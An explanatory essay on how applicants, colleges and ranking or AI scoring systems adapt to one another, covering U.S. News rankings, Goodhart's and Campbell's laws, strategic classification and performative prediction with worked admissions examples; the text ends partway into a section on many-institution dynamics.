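# When applicants, colleges and AI scoring systems adapt to one another

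## Who is scored, who does the scoring, and what makes a score valid?

Colleges, employers and lenders often use scores to choose among people. A score is a number or grade that stands in for something the institution cannot observe directly. When a score decides who gets a place or a loan, people change what they do to raise it, and the institution often responds by changing the rule it set. US college admissions is the best-documented case of this feedback loop.

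Colleges score applicants, and U.S. News & World Report, which has ranked American colleges since 1983, scores colleges. College presidents, provosts (chief academic officers) and deans also score one another's institutions in a survey that feeds the ranking. Applicants use language models to draft or polish essays, and some colleges now have AI models read those essays. A college that buys such a model has to score it too, for instance by comparing its marks with those of the admissions staff. In what follows, an evaluator is any person, institution or AI system that sets or applies a scoring rule. The same college can be an evaluator when its staff read applications in winter and be ranked itself when the new list comes out in September.

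### How admission to a US college works

The United States has no national entrance examination and no central office that allocates places. Each college chooses its own students, and one applicant may apply to a dozen colleges. Applicants send their school grades, often with essays and letters of recommendation. Many also send a result from the SAT or the ACT, two competing standardised tests that cover English and mathematics and that colleges treat as interchangeable. The SAT is scored from 400 to 1600 and the ACT from 1 to 36. Test-optional colleges let applicants choose whether to submit a result, and test-blind colleges ignore results even if applicants submit them.

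Nearly all selective colleges use what they call holistic review, according to *College Admissions*, a research digest (Klasik, 2025). Staff consider a wide range of academic and non-academic factors together, and may judge them in light of what the applicant's school offered. Colleges weigh the factors differently and rarely publish the weights, so applicants have to guess part of the rule they are adapting to.

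Most colleges accept most of their applicants. Klasik puts 21% of all colleges, and roughly 30% of four-year colleges, in the three most competitive categories of the 2019 Barron's ratings. Those colleges account for only 11% of enrolments, partly because they keep their classes small to protect their prestige. Competition over scores therefore mostly involves a minority of students. But the rewards are large, because graduates of selective colleges gain more economically from their degrees, and top banks, law firms and consultancies rely heavily on Ivy League credentials when they hire.

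Yield is the share of admitted students who enrol. It matters because it affects the acceptance rate, which is commonly used as a rough measure of prestige. If a college has 20,000 applicants and 1,000 places, and half of those it admits will enrol, it has to admit 2,000 people, and its acceptance rate is 10%. If it raises its yield to 80%, say by favouring applicants who have promised to attend, it needs to admit only 1,250, and the rate drops to 6.25%. The college now looks much harder to get into, though its applicants and class size are the same.

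U.S. News combines up to 17 measures into one number per college and sorts the colleges by it. UCLA Alumni's *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking* gives the weights for the 2026 edition, which came out in September 2025, as they apply to a university that reports no SAT or ACT results:

| Part of the formula | Weight | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Student outcomes | 57% | Graduation and retention rates, results for students on Pell grants (federal aid for low-income families), debt, later earnings |
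| Peer assessment | 20% | Marks from 1 to 5 given by leaders of other colleges |
| Faculty resources | 19% | Salaries, student-faculty ratio, share of full-time staff, spending per student |
| Faculty research | 4% | Citations and publications in leading journals |

UCLA slipped from 15th to 17th in the country even though its six-year graduation rate rose from 92% to 93% and slightly more of its first-year students returned for a second year. Its student-faculty ratio had worsened, the gap in graduation rates between Pell students and others had widened, and its peer mark had dropped from 4.4 to 4.3. The alumni office suspects that the drop in the peer mark caused the fall, though it has an interest in blaming something small and forgivable. Whatever the cause, a college can improve and still fall in the ranking, because its rank depends on what other colleges do.

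The source of the data also matters. U.S. News announced that its 2023 ranking would not rely on data supplied by colleges, a claim that Kelchen (2023) judged "mostly true" in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*. UCLA Alumni's account of the 2026 edition still lists self-reported university figures alongside federal data. Columbia University's false figures exposed self-reporting as a weak point in 2022.

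### Target quality, score, validity, gaming and improvement

Suppose a college wants to know how likely each applicant is to graduate. That likelihood is the target quality, meaning what the evaluator wants to know. The college can't observe it before the student enrolls, so it instead uses a score, which in this example is a mark from 1 to 5 that a staff member gives the applicant's essay. Suppose also that in past years 90% of students with a 5 graduated, compared with 75% of students with a 3.

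Validity is how well the score tracks the target quality in the population the evaluator is scoring now. The essay mark had some validity for those past students, but that doesn't establish its validity for this year's applicants, who may have got their marks in a different way.

Imagine 100 applicants whose own work would earn a 5 and 100 whose own work would earn a 3. Half of the weaker writers hire an editor, who rewrites their essays to the standard of a 5. This is gaming, which means raising a score without raising the target quality. The editing does not improve anyone's chances of graduating. The college now sees 150 applicants with a 5, and if the editor's clients are otherwise typical of the weaker group, 85% of the 150 will graduate. The gap in graduation rates between a 5 and a 3 has shrunk from 15 points to 10, but the admissions office will not find out until the graduation figures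 come in years later. Gaming in this sense need not involve a lie or a broken rule. Plenty of it is legal, and it includes some help that a conscientious parent would pay for.

An applicant who spends the year learning to build an argument may get the same 5, and will also write better at college. Raising a score by raising the target quality is improvement, and an evaluator has no reason to discourage it.

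Gaming and improvement are harder to tell apart than the example suggests, because the distinction depends on what the college is looking for. A student who practises answering SAT mathematics questions at speed is mostly gaming if the college wants to know how much mathematics she understands. But if the college's own examinations are long and hurried, some of that practice counts as improvement. Colleges are also seldom looking for only one thing. Klasik reports that classes admitted on academic factors alone earn less in the long run than those admitted under holistic review, and that lotteries and fixed formulas produce less racially diverse classes. Many disputes about whether a score is valid are disputes about what it should measure.

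### Why an evaluator changes its rule

Evaluators sometimes change their rules because the people or institutions they score have changed. U.S. News removed SAT and ACT results from some of its regional rankings because so many colleges stayed test-optional, as ConsumerAffairs' *US News releases 2026 college rankings with few changes* notes. The publisher still wanted to know much the same thing, but test results no longer covered enough colleges to be useful. A college makes the same kind of change when it gives essays less weight because it suspects that chatbots write them.

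An evaluator may also change its rule because somebody else is scoring the evaluator. *U.S. News & World Report's 2019 College Rankings Prioritize Economic Diversity* (Dobush, 2018) describes a finding by the news site Politico that the ranking rewarded high alumni giving, high test scores and low acceptance rates, and that colleges which admitted more wealthy students were likely to do better on all of these. A college therefore had a reason to prefer the richer of two equally promising applicants, regardless of anything the applicants did. A college that acted on this would be gaming the U.S. News ranking, and its own rule for evaluating applicants would have drifted away from how well they will do once they arrive.

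Better detection of edited essays would help a college whose applicants had learned to game its scoring, but it would not stop a college from selecting applicants to raise its own rank. Colleges do pay deliberate attention to rank. Washington State University, for example, had a task force on the subject, whose report, Kane and French's *The 2023 U.S. News & World Report Task Force Findings*, came out in September 2023.

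U.S. News also depends on readers, on at least some cooperation from the colleges, and on critics not discrediting it. It changed its formula after the Politico study, though by Dobush's account the order of the colleges barely moved. In September 2026 it added a factor for earnings by major, and MIT replaced Princeton at the top after 15 years, as The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking* (2026) reported. Readers cannot tell from the positions how much of such a change came from the colleges and how much from the publisher. Kelchen, who compiles a rival ranking for the *Washington Monthly*, ignores the positions and reads the methodology.

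Courts can also rewrite a rule from outside, as the Supreme Court did when it ended race-conscious admissions.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two sayings from the 1970s describe what happens to a measure when people start to act on it. Goodhart's law comes from central banking. When Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England, economists relied on equations linking the quantity of money people hold to incomes and interest rates. If such an equation held steady, a central bank could hope to steer the economy by controlling the quantity of money. "Money" has several definitions, some covering little more than cash and current accounts, others adding savings deposits. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now* that the equations became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown was almost always in the equation for the definition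 the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart made a joke of this in a footnote to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies the paper as *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote him as writing that a regular pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts to use it for control. By 1997 Goodhart remembered the line as blunter, without "tend to", and found it odd that his public reputation rested on a minor footnote.

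The observation is only suggestive, because every economic relationship was disturbed in those years. The chosen measure failed worse than similar ones, which points to control as a cause, but chance could also explain this. If a central bank picked the measure with the steadiest past record, some of that steadiness was luck, and the record would have worsened anyway. A college that picks the best predictor out of twenty runs the same risk. Goodhart himself tied the law to the Lucas critique, which supplies the mechanism the footnote lacked. The economist Robert Lucas argued that people adjust their behaviour when a policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding under the new one.

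The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities that draws on an earlier chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her example was that the more everyone expects an upper second, the less an upper second distinguishes one student from another. Taken literally, the sentence is too strong. In the essay example above, the mark lost a third of its power to separate applicants when it became a target, but a college would still have been better off using it.

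Goodhart's law covers only the loss of information, but Campbell's law, which comes from the evaluation of social programmes, also covers harm to the thing measured. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, presented a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's footnote. Dartmouth College published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), and a journal reprinted it as Campbell (1979). The law states that the more heavily people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes ...". For example, a college might admit a different class from the one it would otherwise have chosen, for the sake of its rank.

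Because Campbell's law is a matter of degree, it predicts that indicators should be less reliable when more depends on them. Campbell's example was Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though officials took elaborate precautions with the vote count and hardly any with the census. Votes had long decided jobs and money, while the census had decided very little until recently. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", which it is, but he took it seriously and briefly extended the point to entrance examinations.

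His clearest case is a school experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. When challenged, they said the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. In effect, they denied that the score stood for any target quality. Campbell wrote that most people thought this scandalous but were undecided about tutoring pupils on similar questions from other tests. Much SAT preparation consists of this kind of tutoring.

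## How does gaming change what a score tells the evaluator?

The contractors in Texarkana knew the formula for their pay and chose the easiest way to earn more. Strategic classification, the study of decision rules applied to people who change their data in response to the rule, assumes that applicants do the same. It also assumes that a college can predict, to some extent, how applicants will respond and set its rule accordingly.

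### A game with two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between Jury, here the college, and Contestant, here the applicant. In its opening example, a college might want to count the books in an applicant's home because studies had found that children from homes with many books do better at school. Parents who learned this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

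The college first publishes a rule, f, that assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to any data an applicant might present. An applicant whose true data are x can present y instead at a cost of c(x, y), which leaves her with f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so she changes her data only if the college would reject x and the lowest-cost version it would accept costs less than 2.

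The college's payoff is the probability that f(y), its decision based on the changed data, equals h(x), the correct decision based on the original data. This definition makes every change count as gaming, so a child who read the new books and learned from them would count the same as one who never opened them.

Suppose a college wants households with at least 100 books, and any family would buy up to 50 books to get a place. If the college asks for 100 books, every family with 50 or more gets in. If it asks for 150, only families that started with at least 100 get in, as the college wanted. The higher requirement works because it allows for the books families will buy. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then reacts.

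Books are an easy case because the cost of reaching a higher total is the price of the extra books. Hardt and colleagues call costs of this general kind separable. For these they give a method that learns from past cases a rule whose accuracy comes as close as one likes to the best possible. They tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using simulated spammer responses and a rough estimate of what it costs a spammer to, say, remove a link to malware. The method beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was well off and there was only a little gaming.

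The problem is much harder with arbitrary costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of possible cases grows. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no fast method finds even a locally best rule, meaning one that no small adjustment would improve, unless the problem classes P and PLS turn out to be the same. These results describe worst cases, and an admissions office doesn't need the best possible rule, but they help explain why evaluators tend to watch what happens and then adjust.

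The game also assumes that everyone can see the rule. Most selective colleges keep theirs vague, and fear of gaming is a common argument for secrecy. Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. In admissions, secrecy probably also favours the minority of applicants whose school counsellors have watched a college's decisions long enough to know a good deal about its rule.

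### A thousand applicants for 300 places

Suppose a college has 300 places and 1,000 applicants, whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, with ten applicants per point. If nobody games the score, each applicant's score equals her quality. The college sets the cutoff at 70 and admits the best 300.

Now suppose every applicant can add up to 20 points to her score without changing her quality, and would add all 20 if that got her a place. If the college left the cutoff at 70, everyone with a quality of 50 or more could clear it, so 500 people would qualify for 300 places. If it raises the cutoff to 90, only applicants with a quality of 70 or more can reach it, so the college admits the same 300 people as before. The 100 applicants above 90 don't need to game, but the 200 between 70 and 90 have to add ten points each on average to get the places they would have had if nobody gamed.

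Even here the college loses some information, though it gets every admission decision right. All 200 of those applicants present a score of exactly 90, so the college can no longer tell a 71 from an 89, which would matter if it also wanted to award scholarships.

Suppose instead that only half the applicants can add points, perhaps because only half can afford a tutor, and that the two halves are equally good. A cutoff of 90 would now leave 100 places empty, so the college has to lower it to 80 to fill them all. That admits the 200 coached applicants with a quality of at least 60 and the 100 uncoached applicants with a quality of at least 80. Fifty of the coached applicants admitted have a quality below 70, and they take the places of fifty uncoached applicants between 70 and 80 who are among the best 300.

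The college cannot fix this by moving the cutoff, because an applicant who scores 80 might have scored 80 or 62 without coaching. If it could see who had a tutor, it could require 90 from tutored applicants and 70 from everyone else, and admit the right 300 again. Holistic review is a rough attempt to make such allowances, and it fails if families can hide the tutor. The book-counting game as it stands doesn't cover this case, because Hardt and colleagues let the cost of a change depend only on the applicant's data, and here two applicants with identical data face different costs.

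The college wrongly admits the most people when half the applicants can add the 20 points. If a share p can add them, the cutoff rises to 70 + 20p, and the college wrongly admits 200p(1 − p) people.

| Share who can add 20 points | Cutoff that fills 300 places | Admitted with a quality below 70 | Points bought in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 72 | 18 | 200 |
| 50% | 80 | 50 | 1,000 |
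| 90% | 88 | 18 | 1,800 |
| All | 90 | 0 | 2,000 |

Spending on points rises steadily with the share of applicants who are coached, but the number of mistakes rises and then falls. A free tutoring programme that raised the coached share from 10% to 50% would nearly triple the number of mistakes. Extending it to 90% would bring the number back down, but the few applicants still without a tutor would then face a cutoff of 88.

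The college might not notice any of this. The average quality of the admitted class is 85 with no gaming and 83.3 when half the applicants are coached, even though one admitted student in six is then there by mistake. The college's records don't show the 50 people who should have had those places.

### Muddled information

The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no trait, here the ability to buy points. The evaluator loses information because people differ in their ability to game. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives the general argument. Each person has a natural action, what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily she can push the action higher. The evaluator sees only the action she finally takes. A high action may come from either source, and as the stakes rise it reveals more about gaming ability and less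 about the natural action. This mechanism can produce Campbell's law without any cheating, as long as people respond to the same incentive by different amounts.

Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a version simple enough to calculate:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the score, η the natural action and γ the gaming ability. The weight that the decision puts on the score is β, and m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. If everyone has the same γ, all scores go up by the same amount and the evaluator can subtract it. If γ varies and has nothing to do with η, the share of the variation in scores that reflects the natural action is

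σ_η² / (σ_η² + m²β²σ_γ²)

where σ_η and σ_γ are the standard deviations of η and γ. Set both to 1, and m to 1 as well. The share is then 80% when β is 0.5, 50% when β is 1 and 20% when β is 2. The more weight the evaluator puts on the score, the less the score is worth.

One evaluator's use of a score can also make it less informative to another. Suppose a scholarship fund starts using SAT results that a college already uses. Students now have another reason to prepare, and Frankel and Kartik show that in such a situation the college can learn less from the scores, though it has changed nothing.

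All of this assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. If better students are also better at raising their scores, gaming widens the score gaps between stronger and weaker applicants. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* compares a stronger positive correlation between the two to a reduction in the inequality of gaming ability, which improves information. With standard deviations of 1 and mβ equal to 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share from 50% to 75%.

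Researchers have tested this in Brazil, where more than five million people sit the ENEM, a national examination, each year. The ENEM began as a check on secondary schools, and students had little at stake. From 2009 to 2017 the federal universities, which charge no tuition and admit on examination results alone, replaced their own entrance examinations with the ENEM, some at once and others five or more years later. This staggered switch let Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2023), in *Stakes and Signals*, compare similar school-leavers who took the same examination with high or low stakes, depending on their state and year.

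As the theory predicts, higher stakes favoured those with the means to prepare. The score gap between private-school and public-school students widened by about 10% because private-school students scored higher, with especially large gains at private schools whose curriculum was geared to the examination. But the scores also became better at predicting who would stay in college and graduate, with correlations rising by 10–30%, depending on the measure. The earnings data came from too early in the students' careers to be very informative.

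This does not contradict Frankel and Kartik, whose result concerns the natural action. A university wants to know who will graduate, and a student's willingness to prepare for months may be a good sign of that. The preparation may also have taught students something. Private-school students improved across a wide range of skills, and they tended to improve most in the skills that better predict later success. Some students also probably don't try very hard on a test that does nothing for them, which would make the low-stakes score a poor measure of what they can do. The universities got a more useful score, but public-school students fell further behind as a result.

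### When competition leaves the order unchanged

When every applicant could add 20 points, the college still admitted the right people. In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022) prove a similar result without assuming that everyone can add the same number of points. Their applicants compete for a fixed number of places and choose how much effort to make. An applicant's score is g(e) × f(θ), where e is her effort and θ is her rank in skill. More effort always raises the score, but each extra unit adds less. Effort also imposes a burden, p(e), which rises faster as effort increases and is the same function for everyone.

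The college ranks applicants by score, and a higher rank never lowers an applicant's chance of admission. In equilibrium, when nobody can do better by changing her effort given what the others are doing, each applicant has the same chance of admission as if the college had ranked people by skill. This is because a more skilled applicant can reach any given score with less effort. If that score is worth reaching for a less skilled applicant, it is worth reaching for her too, so nobody finds it worthwhile to overtake a more skilled competitor.

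Applicants still have to put in the effort, and those who get in work just hard enough that the people below the line would be worse off trying to catch them. Liu and colleagues illustrate their model with f(θ) = 2θ, g(e) = √e and p(e) = e², and a college that takes the top 20%. With those functions, the weakest applicant to get in puts in effort worth the entire value of the place, and the strongest puts in effort worth 41% of it. Together, the admitted applicants' effort uses up about 65% of the value of their places, and the college admits the same people it would have admitted anyway. Whether that is waste depends on the kind of effort. Liu and colleagues count higher scores as a benefit to the college and to society, so the effort they have in mind is closer to studying than to hiring an editor.

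The result depends on the assumption that there is only one kind of skill and that all applicants find effort equally hard. Liu and colleagues also consider two equally skilled groups, one of which has a better environment, such as a well-resourced school, and so gets a higher score from the same effort. Applicants are then no longer admitted in order of skill. If the favoured group scores 25% higher for the same effort, and the functions are the same as before, 29% of that group gets in, compared with 11% of the other. Those admitted from the other group have to work harder to get in.

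The rank-preservation result assumes that all applicants can raise their scores on the same terms, and the half-coached example assumes they can't, so the two don't conflict. American applicants clearly don't have the same terms, since only some families can pay for tutors, but the size of the error depends on how many points tutoring adds.

### Improvement, wasted effort, gaming and reversed incentive

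Hardt and colleagues treat all adaptation as gaming, and Liu and colleagues treat all effort as useful. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) allows for both gaming and useful effort. In its model, a person changes her data only if the change moves her from rejected to accepted. She may be qualified or unqualified before the change, and either one after it, which gives four cases. The table illustrates them with examples from admissions.

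| Kind of adaptation | Qualified before? | Qualified after? | Example | Effect on the college's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | No | Yes | A student fills the gaps in her algebra and passes the mathematics requirement | None, since a correct rejection becomes a correct admission |
| Wasted effort | Yes | Yes | A good writer with a plain style pays an editor to make her essay showier | Better, since a mistaken rejection becomes a correct admission |
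| Gaming | No | No | A weak writer submits an essay that someone else wrote | Worse, since a correct rejection becomes a mistaken admission |
| Reversed incentive | Yes | No | A future engineer drops advanced mathematics to protect her grades and arrives unprepared | None, since one mistake replaces another |

In one of their tables, Góis and colleagues mark reversed incentive as a loss for the institution, but their formula counts both kinds of mistake equally, so accuracy doesn't change.

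In the example with 300 places, when everyone could buy points, all 200 applicants who did so were wasting effort in this sense. When only half could, 100 did, of whom 50 were gaming and 50 were wasting effort. The 50 uncoached applicants who lost their places did not adapt, so they are not in the table.

Improvement does nothing for a college that values only accuracy, because accuracy gives as much credit for turning away a weak applicant as for admitting a strong one. Góis and colleagues also consider an institution that prefers admitting the strong applicant, and it does gain from improvement. Every kind of adaptation benefits the applicant in the short run, because each ends in acceptance. But if she then fails her courses, and the failure harms her more than the place benefited her, gaming and reversed incentive leave her worse off.

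How applicants adapt to a college depends largely on what it looks at. Góis and colleagues distinguish causal features, which help bring about the outcome, from spurious ones, which go along with the outcome only because something unobserved affects both. In their example of a bank, an applicant's income may be causal and her education spurious. Books in the home are spurious if a child benefits from having the kind of parents who buy books, not from the books themselves.

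They work through a numerical example, retold here as a story about admissions. Applicants' preparation is spread evenly from −1 to 1. Half of them also have an advantage worth 0.5, say a settled home, and a student will do well if her preparation and advantage add up to at least 0. The college cannot see the advantage, but it can count books, and settled homes have more of them. Each applicant will spend up to 0.5 to get in.

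The rule that best fits past applicants gives some credit for books. Once applicants respond to it, 87% get in, and 16% of all applicants get in and then do badly. A rule that ignores the books and requires a preparation of at least 0 admits 75% and makes no mistakes. Applicants between −0.5 and 0 raise their preparation to 0, which is enough to do well with or without the advantage. Half of them would have done well anyway, so their effort is wasted, but the other half will do well only because they prepared more.

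The stricter rule can be better for applicants too. If getting in is worth 0.5, applicants on average prefer the stricter rule when the harm of getting in and doing badly is at least 0.43. At that level, someone who games her way in still gains slightly from admission, before subtracting the burden of gaming.

Góis and colleagues prove that a rule can avoid all mistakes whenever the hidden factors matter only within a limited range and everyone can move outside that range. But if applicants in the example will spend less than a third, a rule that counts the books can make fewer mistakes than one that ignores them. The example also has no limit on places. A college with room for 300 could not take everyone who met its standard, so applicants would again have to compete with one another, as Liu and colleagues describe.

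Apart from the proofs, the evidence comes from simulation, partly because nobody can observe how the same person turns out both with and without the change. Simulation also let Góis and colleagues specify which features were causal. A college would have to find out, for example, whether a year in the debating club makes someone a better student or only attracts people who would have done well anyway.

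## What happens when the evaluator changes the rule and the game repeats?

The one-round game ends once applicants have responded to the rule. A real college then refits its rule to the applications it has received, and the next applicants respond to the refitted rule. Over the years the rule may settle, swing back and forth, or keep moving in one direction, and even if it settles, it may not be a good rule.

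### Predictions that change the outcome

Prediction is performative when using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a general theory of this problem, but economists had argued about it long before. Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it.

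Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell the argument with a drawing in *Performative Prediction*, a review with the same main title as Perdomo's paper. The drawing is a square, with the forecast from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome up the side. If a small change in the forecast only ever causes a small change in the outcome, the curve linking them runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge. It must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

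A prediction can change its own outcome even when nobody is gaming it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation service that sends drivers down a quiet road and so fills it with traffic. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate in order to help them, and if the help works, the predictions turn out wrong.

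### When refitting settles

Suppose a college marks essays against a benchmark, θ, which should equal the average score of its applicants' essays. A higher benchmark makes applicants work harder or hire more help, so the average comes out at 10 + 0.5θ. The college starts with a benchmark of 0 and sees an average of 10. It resets the benchmark to 10 and sees 15, then to 15 and sees 17.5. The averages approach 20, and at 20 the college has no reason to change the benchmark.

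If applicants respond more strongly, so that the average is 10 + 1.2θ, the benchmark never settles under the same procedure. A high benchmark might instead make applicants give up, and then the average falls as the benchmark rises. The table shows what happens in each case when the college resets the benchmark every year to the latest average.

| Average score when the benchmark is θ | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | In the long run |
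|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | Settles at 20 |
| 10 + 1.2θ | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | Grows without limit |
| 100 − 1.2θ | 40 | 52 | 37.6 | 54.9 | 34.1 | 59.0 | Swings ever wider |

Real marks have a maximum. If it is 100 and the response is 1.2, the average would reach it in year 7, and the mark would no longer distinguish between applicants.

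Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a population ε-sensitive if changing the rule by one unit moves the data by at most ε units, where the distance between two applicant pools is the least average change that would turn one into the other. Refitting then settles on a single rule if

ε < γ / β

γ describes how sharply the evaluator's error curves upwards around the best-fitting rule, and β describes how strongly a change in the data can tilt that curve. (Frankel and Kartik use the same letters for different things.) Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the final rule by at most εβ/γ. If the college measures its error by the squared gap between benchmark and score, γ and β are equal, so the limit on sensitivity is 1. This is why the rule settles at a sensitivity of 0.5 but not at 1.2.

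For each assumption in the theorem, Perdomo and colleagues also construct an example in which that assumption fails and repeated refitting never settles. Refitting can also fail to settle when outcomes respond abruptly to predictions. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the refitted prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

They also tried refitting on real credit records for 18,357 people, with ten facts about each. Borrowers could change three of these facts, such as the number of open credit lines, and a formula simulated their responses. Refitting settled within a few rounds when the simulated borrowers responded weakly, but failed to settle when they responded strongly. The theorem guaranteed that refitting would settle only for the weakest response they tried, so refitting can work in cases the theorem does not cover.

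An evaluator can sometimes reduce the swings by keeping old data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that refitting on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one settles for a broader class of problems than refitting on the latest round alone. If the college in the last row of the table pooled the latest two years, its benchmarks would be 52, 44.8, 41.9 and 48.0, and would approach 45.5. In the middle row, pooling would slow the benchmark's climb but not stop it.

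All of this assumes that the same rule always brings the same response, which is doubtful in admissions. Some tutoring firms that opened when a test mattered stay open after a college stops asking for it, and families remember what worked for an older child. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which the population responds gradually. Refitting can settle in these cases too, if sensitivity stays within a suitably adapted limit.

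### A stable rule and the best rule

A rule is stable if refitting it on the data that results from using it gives the same rule. The best rule is the one with the lowest error once people have responded. When applicants game the rule, the best one is the rule a college would choose if it moved first and foresaw their response.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their numbers can also describe a college. Suppose half the applicants took calculus at school. If the college's predictions had no effect, 70% of these students would do well at college, compared with 30% of the others. But the college gives more attention to students it expects to do well, so for every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50%, the student's true chance moves 2 points in the same direction. If the college predicts 70% and 30%, the actual rates will be 74% and 26%. If it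 keeps updating its predictions to match the results, they settle at 75% and 25%, where they are exactly right.

The college could get a lower error by exaggerating. If it predicted 83% and 17%, the true figures would be 77% and 23%, so each prediction would be off by nearly 7 points. Yet the average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183, because the students' results would have become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The "best" predictions by this measure can therefore be bad for some students, since the college would lower its error at the expense of those who didn't take calculus.

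*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable rule can even be the worst one available. Suppose the college sorts applicants by surname, A to M and N to Z, which has no natural effect on their success, and that true chances now move 6 points for every 10-point change in the prediction. Refitting leads the college to a stable rule that predicts 50% for everyone, which is accurate and fair. But that rule also has the highest squared error of any prediction based on surnames, 0.25, because outcomes are hardest to predict when the chance of success is 50%. If the college instead predicted success for everyone from A to M and failure for everyone else, the groups' success rates would become 80% and 20%, and its squared error would be 0.20.

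When people respond only weakly, the rule that repeated refitting settles on is close to the rule with the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two is at most proportional to the sensitivity. Gaming gives a milder example than surnames do. In Frankel and Kartik's formula, with every standard deviation set to 1, if a college refits the weight on a score each year, the weight might go from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73 before settling near 0.68. A weight of 0.59 would give about 9% less error than a weight of 0.68, but applicants who face the lower weight game less, so refitting on their scores would raise the weight.

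A college can easily check that a rule is stable by refitting it and seeing that nothing changes. But to know that the rule is the best, the college would need to know how applicants would respond to rules it has never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber, because what the college sees under that rule gives it no reason to change its beliefs.

### Who moves first

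In the one-round game, the college moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that when the game repeats, the side that adapts more slowly leads. If applicants adapt many times between changes to the rule, they find their best response well before the next change, so the college has to choose its rule with that response in mind. If the college refits its rule many times between applicants' moves, the applicants have to anticipate how the college will respond.

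Groups of ride-hailing drivers have led in this way by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and logging back on.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions on each side's losses, simple learning procedures bring the two sides to the outcome in which the one that adapts more slowly leads. They also prove that both sides can be better off if the applicants lead. For example, suppose a college predicts how well applicants will do by multiplying their scores by a weight. True scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and without gaming the right weight is 1. Every applicant can add up to 2 points to their score without effort or expense.

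| | College leads | Applicants lead |
|---|---|---|
| Points each applicant adds | 2 | 1 |
| Weight the college puts on the score | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in each applicant's predicted result | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| College's avoidable loss (half the squared error, without the noise) | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When applicants lead, they add no more than one point, because adding more would make the college cut the weight so much that the applicants would end up worse off.

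Two features of the model that don't suit admissions very well produce this result. First, Zrnic and colleagues treat all applicants as one player. A single applicant among 50,000 has no influence on the weight, so she has no reason to hold back unless everyone else does. Second, the college in the example cannot subtract a constant. If it could, it would take the same inflation off everybody's score and lose nothing, whoever moved first.

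In a second example, without the uniform inflation, only people who deserve rejection game the score, and both sides still do at least as well when the applicants lead. The experiments all use simulated data and run for up to 50,000 rounds, with 100 or 200 moves by the faster side in each, whereas an admissions office gets one round a year.

In admissions, applicants may adapt faster in some respects and colleges in others. An applicant with a chatbot can rewrite an essay in an afternoon, but a college rarely changes its rule mid-season, so on essays the college moves first and applicants respond. Students choose their school courses over about four years, during which a college can change its view of those courses several times.

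### Many institutions and many applicants

A model of one college and one pool of applicants leaves out how colleges and applicants copy what works for others. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models a population of lenders and a population of borrowers using evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how traits spread. A strategy spreads if it does better than the average in its own population, and nobody calculates a best response.

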